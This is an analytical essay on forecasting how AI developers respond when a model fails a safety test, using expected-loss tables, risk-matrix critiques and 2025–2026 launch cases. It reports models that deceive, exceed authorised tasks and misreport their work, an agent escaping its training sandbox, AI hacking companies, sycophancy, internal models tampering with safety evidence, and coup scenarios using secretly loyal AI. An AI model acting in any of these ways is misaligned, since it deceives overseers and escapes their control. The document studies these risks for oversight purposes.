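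On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government used export-control rules to order a suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count because the question was about initial releases, and Anthropic had already released both models.

It's fair to stick to the wording, since forecasters can't be scored on a question that changes afterwards. But an analyst who recorded only "no restriction yet" would lose most of the information. A government had shown it was willing to interrupt access to a leading model, which should raise the probability that it will one day block a release. It had also acted after the release, as the late forecasters said governments tend to. How far the estimate should move depends on how similar interrupting access is to blocking a release, which is the reference-class problem again.

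### Calibration without cases

An expert is calibrated if the things she calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Nobody can check this from one event. If she gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, her estimate could have been right or ten times too high.

It takes many forecasts to check whether a forecaster's small probabilities are accurate. Suppose she gives 1% to each of 100 unrelated events and none happens. The chance of that result is 37% if she is right and 90% if the true figure is 0.1%, so it favours the lower figure by only about 2.5 to one. By the rule of three, she would need about 300 such forecasts without an event before anyone could reject her 1% at the usual 5% level. This test can't be applied to a forecast that AI will kill a tenth of humanity, because there aren't 300 independent ways for that to happen.

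The alternative is to test experts on related questions that resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute does some of this in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, where the panel predicted near-term results on METR's measure of the length of task that AI can complete. An expert who is badly wrong about those results deserves less trust about what AI will do in 2050. But skill on one type of question may not carry over to another. The superforecasters in Todd's comparison underestimated AI progress, and someone who predicts test scores well may still be poor at judging how companies, governments and attackers will respond to them.

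The Canadian analysts studied by Mandel and Barnes earned their good record mostly on fairly familiar events. Such a record can show that events an analyst rates 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, but not whether her 0.1% estimate should have been 1%. That tenfold difference could decide whether the institute spends anything on the problem. Researchers can check small probabilities for consistency, for example by asking whether she gives a catastrophe a higher probability than a broader category of events that includes it, but consistent estimates can still be wrong.

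I don't think experts can be shown to be calibrated on unprecedented catastrophes, although some can earn more trust than others. Experts can be tested on the steps that lead to a catastrophe, such as how often safeguards fail in drills or how quickly companies notice a break-in. The institute can then use their judgement for the steps nobody can test, and report which steps those are.

The institute may not need an exact figure. Jackson and colleagues observe that two risk models can give very different estimates of yearly damage and still identify the same safeguard as the one that would reduce it most. The institute can test its list in a similar way by recalculating the ranking under each defensible prior, reference class and detection rate. If B stays ahead of D every time, the institute can decide which course is most likely without settling the exact probability of D. If the order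 changes with the detection rate, the next step is to find out whether anyone inside the company would report D.

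## Ranking by danger

As the U.S. Army recognises, how dangerous D is depends largely on the user's own plan, so even a perfect estimate of D's probability wouldn't measure its danger. The Boers at Duffer's Drift had good reason to fear fifty men hidden in the riverbed because they wanted to use the crossing. If they had decided to leave their wagons behind and ford the river ten miles away, the same fifty men would hardly have mattered.

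### One list, different losses

Suppose a regulator can check any model a developer releases publicly and order its withdrawal, but has no right to look inside the company. The table lists the testing institute's starting probabilities for the four original courses alongside the regulator's losses, which are invented and use a scale where 1 is a minor nuisance. The *expected loss* of a course is its probability multiplied by the loss if the developer takes it.

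| Course | Probability | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Delay | 0.30 | 1 | 0.3 |
| B. Vetted customers only | 0.40 | 5 | 2 |
| C. Release to all, threshold revised | 0.20 | 30 | 6 |
| D. Internal use only | 0.10 | 50 | 5 |

B is the most likely course, D is the most dangerous, and C has the largest expected loss.

D does so much damage because the regulator can't see it. Suppose internal use of the faulty model does 5 points of damage a month and continues for ten months before a leak reveals it. If a new law let the regulator inspect the company every three months, an inspector would find the practice within three months, so the loss from D would fall from 50 to 15 and its expected loss to 1.5. C, at 30, would then be the most dangerous course, although the developer's options would be the same. This ranking depends on the inspectors finding the practice the first time. If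 they missed it once, it would continue for six months and D would tie with C.

Other users would rank the list differently. A hospital's computer-security team would probably put C first, because criminals could use the released model against the hospital the next day, while the developer's internal use hardly affects it. A launch customer would worry about A, which the regulator scores at 1, because a delay could ruin a product it has already sold. Anyone who borrows a threat ranking should therefore find out what the people who made it were trying to protect.

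The table also has no row for "something else", meaning courses of action nobody has described. If that row had a probability of 0.15 and an average loss of 40, its expected loss would be 6. Rescaling the other probabilities would reduce C's expected loss to about 5.1, so "something else" would have the largest expected loss in the table.

### What makes a course dangerous

A single figure such as 50 combines several judgements, and it is easier to check them one at a time.

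| | C. Release to all | D. Internal use, no inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | Many users, most of whom can do limited damage | Fewer users, but the model may shape the company's next one |
| Reversibility | The company can shut down its service, but can't undo what users have done | Engineers can repair their work, unless somebody has stolen the model |
| Speed | Days | Months, or minutes in a theft |
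| Warning time | Weeks, because the launch date is public | None |
| Defences | The regulator can order a withdrawal | None until somebody talks |

Speed and warning time matter only in relation to how long the user needs to respond. If the regulator needs three weeks to obtain an order, it can deal with a harm that strikes within two days if it has a month's notice. It can also deal with a harm that arrives without notice but takes two months to build up, as long as it can see the harm building. D is slow, but the regulator can't see it building, so the slowness doesn't give the regulator more time to respond.

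Inspections are less useful when the damage cannot be reversed. The fall from 50 to 15 depends on damage building up steadily and stopping when an inspector arrives. If most of the danger in D comes from a thief copying the model in the first week, quarterly inspections would barely reduce the loss, and D would remain the most dangerous course.

An analyst can easily count the same factor twice when ranking by danger. She might lower D's loss because D is unlikely, although D's probability already accounts for that. She might also score C as if the regulator had already ordered a withdrawal, then lower the score again because the regulator can order one.

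### Severity scales and risk grids

The regulator's points are hard for anyone else to interpret. A severity scale makes losses comparable by tying each level to harms that people can count. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) includes a six-level scale in a method adapted from nuclear and aerospace engineering.

| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Example |
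|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

The steps between levels grow as the scale rises. Level 2 starts at about 20 times as many deaths as level 1, and level 6 at about 140 times as many as level 5. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this pattern because the effects of AI can cascade through society. They matched the deaths to other kinds of harm, mostly at about $10 million per death. At that rate, the $40 billion for level 4 should be $400 billion, so it is probably a misprint. An assessor who took it literally would rate a $50 billion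 loss one level too high. The figures for lost jobs contain a similar error, with at least 12 million people out of work for a year at level 4 and only 15,000 at level 5.

The matching also involves value judgements. At level 2, for example, 20 deaths count the same as 6,000 people out of work for a year. Someone who thinks the deaths are much worse could rank two courses of action in the opposite order.

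Wisakanto and colleagues use a grid to combine severity with likelihood. Assessors put each scenario in one of nine likelihood bands, most of them ten times as wide as the one below, and the grid converts the scenario's severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. They prefer bands to exact figures to avoid false precision. But the bands are too wide for the developer's list, since A, B and C would all fall into the top one, which runs from one in ten to certainty.

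Grids of this kind have serious mathematical faults. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. They can give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller risk higher. For example, Wisakanto and colleagues' grid assigns a risk level of 7 to a 0.9% chance of 400 million deaths (3.6 million expected deaths), but an 8 to an 11% chance of 50,000 deaths (5,500 expected deaths). *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives another example of a reversed ranking, involving fuel leaks and a US military standard.

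Cox also found that grids can be "worse than useless" when the severe hazards tend to be the unlikely ones. The regulator's list roughly fits this pattern, and many threat lists probably do too. Suppose a grid counts a probability of at least 0.5 as high and a loss of at least 50 as high, and rates a risk "medium" if one of the two is high and "low" if neither is. C is then low and D medium, although C has the larger expected loss. The error can be much bigger. The grid would rate a 0.40 chance of losing 35 as low and a 0.10 chance of losing 65 as medium, although their expected losses are 14 and 6.5. For this pair, the grid is worse than a coin toss, which would pick the bigger risk half the time.

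Using different time periods can also distort a grid. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials estimate the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of other risks over five, because malicious threats change faster. A malicious risk with a 4% chance over two years goes into the 1–5% band. If the threat stayed constant, its chance over five years would be nearly 10%, in the next band up. A regulator comparing a careless developer with a cybercriminal would need to use the same period for both.

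Assessors also have to combine many scenarios into one result. Wisakanto and colleagues take the highest risk level in each group, so that milder scenarios don't lower the result. When assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, they use the highest estimate. This guards against complacency, but the highest of several honest estimates will usually be too high. Taking the highest level also gives a model with one scenario at level 7 the same result as a model with fifty. Their workbook tallies all the scenarios and records the reasons for each rating, and readers should look at those before the combined result.

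### Three rules for choosing a plan

The regulator can't decide what to do from a ranking of courses alone, even a correct one, because some losses are easier to reduce than others. Suppose it has no inspection rights yet and can adopt only one new measure. The table shows the loss that would remain under each course.

| Plan | A | B | C | D | Expected loss, all courses | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
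| Nothing new | 1 | 5 | 30 | 50 | 13.3 | 50 |
| Audit how the company vets customers | 1 | 1 | 30 | 50 | 11.7 | 50 |
| Keep a team ready to order a withdrawal on launch day | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 9.3 | 50 |
| Inspect internal use every three months | 1 | 5 | 30 | 15 | 9.8 | 30 |

A regulator will choose the audit if it plans for the most likely course, the launch-day team if it minimises expected loss, and the inspections if it minimises worst-case loss.

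Planning for the most likely course works best when that course is far more likely than the others. If B had a probability of 0.94, and A, C and D had 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the audit would reduce the expected loss by about 3.8, and neither of the other plans would reduce it by more than 0.4. The regulator could then choose well without estimating the losses very carefully. With the original probabilities, a regulator following the same rule would fund the plan that reduces the expected loss the least.

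Minimising expected loss suits a regulator that makes many similar decisions and can recover from its mistakes. If it oversees dozens of developers for years, good luck with one will tend to offset bad luck with another, and its total losses should be fairly close to the expected figure. But the rule can be sensitive to small errors in the probabilities. If D's probability were 0.12 instead of 0.10 and C's stayed at 0.20, the rule would favour the inspections over the launch-day team. Reasonable estimates based on four years without a case can differ ninefold, so the regulator can't be sure which plan is better.

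The rule is also different from dealing with whichever course has the largest expected loss. If the launch-day team could reduce C's loss only to 15, the inspections would be the better plan, even though C has the largest expected loss on the original list.

Minimising the worst case, often called the *maximin* rule, requires no probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers when the rule makes sense for regulators who can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely they are. He starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule most plausible when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond the minimum that the rule guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives.

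Real regulators usually do care about what they would give up, so Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much they would lose by following the rule. For this regulator, the inspections are a good choice because they lower the worst loss from 50 to 30 and, if the probabilities are roughly right, raise the expected loss by only 0.5 compared with the launch-day team. But if inspections could reduce D's loss only to 45, the worst loss would fall by just 5 and the expected loss would be 3.5 higher than with the launch-day team, so the regulator would need a much stronger reason to choose them.

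### Worst cases that keep getting worse

Critics of worst-case planning object that an analyst can always make the worst case worse. In the first draft of D, employees use a faulty model for ten months, and the loss is 50. In the second, a thief steals the model, and the loss is 500. In the third, the thief uses it to start a pandemic, and the loss is 50,000. Each addition makes the story less probable, but the maximin rule ignores probability, so D would get the whole budget and C would get nothing, even though its harm is more likely. The analyst could also write a similar story about A, in which the delay lets a more reckless rival launch first. If every course can end in the same catastrophe, the rule can't be used to choose between them.

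Multiplying by probability doesn't fully solve the problem. If the regulator gives the pandemic story a probability of one in a thousand, the story adds 50 to the total expected loss, more than everything else on the list combined. The total then depends on whether that probability is one in a thousand or one in a million, which nobody can check.

One remedy is to exclude implausible scenarios. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein discusses, would apply the maximin rule only to "realistic" threats. The British register similarly uses a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic is already judging its probability. That is a fair point, but the remedy is still useful because it is easier to judge that something is wildly improbable than to choose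 between 0.10 and 0.12.

A plausible worst case can still take up too much attention. According to NHS Providers (2024), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that Britain's planners relied too heavily on a single scenario, pandemic influenza, and concentrated on dealing with a disease's impact instead of preventing its spread. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* recommends replacing single reasonable worst cases with a wider range of scenarios. The planners' mistake seems to have been preparing for the wrong disease, more than imagining something too terrible. A regulator that prepared only for theft could make the same mistake.

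Precautions have costs and risks of their own. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that a strict rule against creating risks forbids every option, because even doing nothing creates some. In his later essay, he imagines a technology that could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and lose $10 million at worst. If banning it would cost nothing, the maximin rule requires a ban, even though society could easily absorb the loss.

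Defenders of worst-case planning reply that some losses are unrecoverable. Good and bad luck can balance out over many decisions only if the decision-maker survives to make them. A 1% yearly chance of an unrecoverable disaster may look small beside ordinary losses, but over fifty years it becomes 39%. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, adds that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians may delay precautions that cost money now when the benefits come much later. These are good reasons to correct estimates that are too low, but they don't require abandoning expected loss.

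The reply justifies special treatment for irreversible losses, which aren't always the largest. The company could probably repair most of the damage from ten months of internal use, but it couldn't get back every copy of a stolen model. The regulator could therefore set a limit on the chance of an unrecoverable loss, reject any plan that exceeds it, and choose among the rest by expected loss. Suppose the limit is 0.5% and one in ten cases of D would lead to a theft. If the probability of D is 0.10, the chance of theft is 1%, so the audit and the launch-day team both exceed the limit. Quarterly inspections would probably exceed it too if thieves strike in the first week, and the regulator would then need a fourth plan, such as requiring the company to protect the model better.

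## Assessing AI developers

So far, the regulator has had to choose its plan using invented probabilities, but developers' decisions in 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence to replace them. The question is what a leading developer (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or OpenAI) will have done one month after the planned launch of a flagship model that failed an internal safety test. The options are still A (delay), B (release to vetted customers), C (release to everyone with a revised threshold), D (internal use only) and E (a weakened version for the public and the full model for employees).

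### Eight launch decisions

In each of these cases, a developer had a safety concern about a model it was preparing to launch or update.

| Date | Model | What the developer did | Closest course |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4o (an update) | Released it to everyone despite some testers' doubts | C |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Released it to everyone, with filters against help with weapons | E |
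| July 2025 | OpenAI's open-weight model | Postponed it for more safety tests | A |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos | Kept it from the public until a safeguarded successor was ready | B or D |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Gave it to selected organisations first, then offered a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests | B or E |
| Disclosed September 2026 | Meta's Muse | Postponed it over safety and security concerns | A |
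| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved the release planned for October | A or D |
| Disclosed November 2026 | Anthropic's new frontier models | Paused general release until it can detect misuse better | A or D |

Only the GPT-6.1 Astra case closely matches the question. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to exceed its authorised tasks. The GPT-4o case is a much looser match because OpenAI had no formal pass mark to revise. Some expert testers thought the update behaved oddly, but OpenAI released it because people in a trial liked it. The update turned out to flatter users, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after its release, as the company explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*.

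Four rows have two possible courses, and in three of them it is unclear who used the model inside the company. A delay counts as course A only if the company also delays wide internal use. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company paused the general release of new models and also delayed "full internal deployment of a frontier model". This was course A if both measures applied to the same model, and course D if employees had full use of the models the public couldn't get.

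| Course | Invented probability | Share of the eight decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A. Delay | 0.30 | 25–50% |
| B. Vetted customers only | 0.40 | 0–25% |
| C. Release to all, threshold revised | 0.20 | 13% |
| D. Internal use only | 0.10 | 0–38% |
| E. Weakened public version | Not on the original list | 13–25% |

Even if B gets every doubtful case, its share only equals A's lowest possible share, although B was the favourite in the invented list. D has the widest range, so learning about internal use would improve the estimates more than adding a few more launches to the table.

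The table probably makes developers look better than they are, because customers can see a missed launch date but not that a model on sale failed a test. The table has at most four delays and one release that followed a failed test. If every delay becomes public but only a quarter of such releases do, the actual numbers would be about four of each. Developers also don't always volunteer bad news. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* notes that Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini AI had hacked into three companies in May.

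Releases continued throughout the autumn. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article from Freedom Bunker, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. There is no public evidence that any of these models failed an internal test. They may all have passed, or one may be an undisclosed case of C.

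The eight cases are also not independent. Developers made or disclosed the last four decisions within three months, after AI agents from several companies had broken into other organisations' systems and while industry leaders were publicly calling for a slowdown. All four may reflect alarm over the same summer's events, so counting them as separate signs of caution may overstate the evidence.

Developers also paused training, which none of the five courses of action covers. OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. It paused training again in September, after an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions, and this time it also suspended evaluations and tool use with its most capable models. In November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of its next model's training by six weeks, to January. Johnson treats this delay and the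 pause on releases as a single measure, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports them separately. An analyst who counted the training delay as course A would be recording the postponement of a model that doesn't exist yet.

### What the developers want

OpenAI describes its decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra as a trade-off. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company had made the model more persistent so that it wouldn't give up on hard tasks. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model also sometimes carried on without asking permission and failed to report accurately what it had done.

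The explanation is believable, but it doesn't show that OpenAI puts safety ahead of revenue. OpenAI planned to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. A coding assistant that lies about its work is a bad product as well as an unsafe one, so a company that cared only about revenue might also have shelved it.

Anthropic's reason for holding back its models is slightly better evidence of caution. Filters against misuse mostly protect people who aren't customers, and they annoy customers whose harmless requests they block. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to improve them, because a company loses less by waiting if it expects the government to interrupt an unsafe launch. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that in June the US government had ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its public release, and that similar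 restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

Anthropic has also weakened its written commitments. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage from the company's earlier safety policy implying that it would temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) argues that total risk depends on every developer, and that if one pauses while the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore makes some commitments that apply only if its competitors do the same. It concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

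People disagree about how firm the old pledge was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite by its author, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if rivals made no similar commitments. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Both accounts may be accurate, in which case the employees promised more than the policy contained.

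Both a company that cared only about revenue and a cautious company that believed the collective-action argument would have dropped the pledge, so we can infer little from the rewrite about which of the two Anthropic is. The rewrite does make it less likely that Anthropic would delay a model *because* of a written rule. But within nine months the company had held back releases and a training run without the pledge in its policy, so dropping a pledge to pause is weak evidence that a company won't pause.

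The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, found the same retreat at all four leading developers. For its index, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic scored highest with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. The panel used evidence up to 3 June 2026, before the summer's incidents and the delays that followed. The institute considers stated commitments an unreliable guide to what companies do, and events in the autumn suggest that companies can do more than they commit to as well as less.

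Vague commitments are another problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe".

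Vague policies make C harder to detect. Managers who have promised to prevent "severe" harm can decide after a failed test that the harm isn't severe, without revising the threshold. The institute's analyst should therefore define C as releasing the full model to everyone after a failed test, whether or not anyone edits the policy. However, Stelling and colleagues scored only documents, and a company with a vague policy may still behave carefully.

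Breaking a policy is also cheap. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, puts Anthropic's revenue at about $35 billion for the year to September 2026, so the maximum fine for one violation equals about 15 minutes of revenue. Bad publicity would probably cost the company more.

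Anthropic's share prospectus, published in October 2026, is better evidence of what the company believes, because a company can be sued for misleading investors. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns in the prospectus that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour in internal use could introduce flaws into future models. So Anthropic knows that D is dangerous. But companies have an incentive to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, and the warning doesn't show that Anthropic plans to avoid D.

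The blogger thezvi reads the same document more pessimistically. He thinks Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. A strict delay, with no wide internal use of the model, would then hurt Anthropic much more than postponing a launch. He also concluded that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic announced two measures on its own, the training delay and a 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier model for research on more capable ones, so he was too pessimistic about small steps, though perhaps not about large ones.

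A company's private lobbying can reveal more than its public proposals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for laws that require testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development. Six weeks earlier, according to Tech Trenches, a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress was much narrower. It would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The gap may mean that the public proposal is insincere, or that Anthropic's lobbyists thought only a narrow bill could pass.

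The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September, is the least useful evidence for an analyst. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but is voluntary and unenforceable. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and they include companies that the Future of Life Institute placed at opposite ends of its ranking, so an analyst can't use a signature to distinguish between them.

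How these companies make decisions is easier to establish than what they aim to do. Anthropic's founders jointly hold a share that carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without its executives' agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute. In all three companies, a few people could choose C after their safety staff recommended A.

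### How a rival changes the choice

Those few people will also be watching their competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) gives a simple model of the pressure this creates. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds transformative AI first and avoids disaster with probability s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures *enmity*, or how much the team would hate to lose.

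Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ, and winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore gains by cutting safety whenever

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e.

The safest level at which neither team wants to change its choice is the lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e), or 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity falls to 0.25, the safety level rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

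In the model, teams also take bigger risks on average when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close can see that a small cut in safety could decide it. Adding teams can raise the risk too.

A real developer can stay in the race after failing a safety test, and can win a later launch after losing one. The model also assumes that safety only slows a team down. Amodei disputes this, describing a "Race to the Top". He reports that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies quickly become interested in it. If safety attracts good staff, it slows a developer less. In the model, if a given amount of safety slowed teams half as much, the leader could sustain twice the level of safety.

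Amodei admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, argues that Anthropic's racing induces others to race towards superintelligence, and that this is a bad trade if Anthropic's own standard of safety is inadequate. Neither Amodei nor the blogger has measured the two effects. The recruiting story comes from the head of the company it portrays favorably, but the modelers didn't test their assumption on companies either.

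The model predicts that a developer with a comfortable lead will delay more readily than one in a close race. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos fits this prediction, since Amodei later wrote that the company had a lead of several months and probably lost much of it by waiting. Meta's delay of Muse fits poorly, because Meta was not leading the field.

The institute could reasonably make one forecast for each of the two situations. The figures below are judgements informed by the eight cases, not calculations from them.

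| Course | If the main rivals are also holding back | If a rival has just launched |
|---|---|---|
| A. Delay | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| B. Vetted customers only | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C. Release to all after a failed test | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| D. Internal use only | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| E. Weakened public version | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Something else | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A is the most likely course in the first situation and E in the second. E ranks high because it lets a company respond to a rival without abandoning the test, and because developers have shown with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4 that they know how to do it. In the second column, the estimate for C is higher than its share of the table to allow for undisclosed releases. Confidence in all the estimates should be low, and lowest for D, because the table is consistent with any estimate from zero to more than a third.

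### The most dangerous courses

For a regulator with no right to inspect the company, D remains the most dangerous of the listed courses. Anthropic's own policy warns that an AI system used throughout a developer's business could influence how the company trains the system's successors and tamper with the evidence the company uses to judge whether they are safe. The company's engineers would then be using the failed model to help repair it.

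Internal use can also harm outsiders directly. In September, the OpenAI agent that escaped its restrictions reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the company's monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI noticed quickly, which is reassuring, but it was monitoring that run, and an institute would want to know how many internal uses get less attention. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before wide internal use instead of afterwards.

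Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, describe a more extreme danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and other helpers, who could refuse. Advanced AI could do much of these helpers' work. A leader could staff an organisation with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Insiders at a developer could secretly train models to be loyal to them, and an army or government could later adopt those models. Or a few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it for strategy, hacking or weapons design while everyone else has much weaker systems.

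The early stages of the last of these would look like D from outside. A chief executive who wanted exclusive access would withhold the model from the public and could cite a failed safety test as a respectable reason.

There are good objections to this scenario. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so exclusive access might not last long enough to be useful. Seizing a country still requires physical force, which companies don't have. The scenario also requires many things to go wrong together. Forethought's defenders can reply that AI-driven research could widen the lead, and that a secretly loyal model adopted by an army would supply the force. These replies make the scenario harder to dismiss, but they also add to the number of things that must go wrong.

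In its policy, Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, developers show that even malicious employees with the most access can't use the models to cause catastrophe. It explicitly includes the chief executive among the people controls should restrict. The recommendation is, however, one of the industry-wide ones that Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone.

Giving the government more control only partly solves the problem, because officials can abuse power too. The technology entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, whom Freedom Bunker quotes, complains that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Forethought's paper also covers coups by heads of state. On present evidence, an institute shouldn't build its main plan around a coup, but records of who uses the most capable models, and for what, would help detect both a coup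 and ordinary internal misuse.

Delay could also be dangerous. If Anthropic's collective-action argument is right, a careful developer that chooses A may let a careless one get ahead. The regulator in the earlier example gave A a loss of 1 because it was protecting the public from a single company's model. A regulator responsible for the whole industry would have to add the harm that a less careful rival might do during the delay.

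### Treating companies as opponents

A developer could fairly complain that a method for predicting enemy attacks will make it look like an enemy. The U.S. Army's warning that military vocabulary can bias the analysis of irregular actors partly supports this complaint.

Adapting threat assessment to AI developers means changing its assumptions as well as its words. An enemy usually opposes the assessment's user, so whatever helps him hurts the user, but a developer and a regulator both lose if a model causes a disaster. An enemy also has reason to hide his plans, so an analyst learns to treat openness as a possible trick. An analyst who applies that habit to a developer could count even an honest disclosure as evidence of deceit.

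The blog Tech Trenches comes close to this mistake. It argues that Anthropic's warnings this year have always coincided with product launches or fundraising, though it admits it can't prove anyone timed them. But busy companies have many such events. If one happens every three weeks, no date is more than 11 days from the nearest, so even a warning issued on a random date would seem suspiciously timed. The blog makes a stronger point when it notes that outsiders never saw the original date for Anthropic's training run and so can't confirm that the company moved it.

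An analyst who thinks of companies as partners can make the opposite error and attribute every delay to conscience. The institute can test for both biases by giving two groups of analysts the same evidence and asking one to estimate the probabilities of "enemy courses of action" and the other the probabilities of "decisions open to the company". If the first group gives C twice the probability that the second does, the wording has affected the estimate.

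Labeling a developer a threat can also change how it behaves. After Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court called the government's actions retaliatory in August, but that a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Whoever is right, a developer that has been through such a dispute may be less willing to tell officials about a failed test. An institute that depends on voluntary disclosure therefore has a practical reason not to call companies enemies, in addition to fairness.

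The complaint is a good reason to change the method's language and to give developers a chance to correct the analysis. The analysis should still list what developers might do, because the regulator's losses from D are the same whether the company is malicious, careless or sincerely mistaken.

### What audits would reveal

Much of the uncertainty in these estimates is about facts that a few people inside each company already know. An auditor with access to the right records could establish several of them.

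| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Every internal safety test, with its date and result | How many failed tests never became public |
| Changes to thresholds, with dates and reasons | Whether managers moved a pass mark after seeing a result |
| Logs of who and what used the model | Whether a delay was A or D |
| Earlier launch and training schedules | Whether a delay was real, and how long it lasted |
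| Notes of the release decision | Who objected, and who overruled them |

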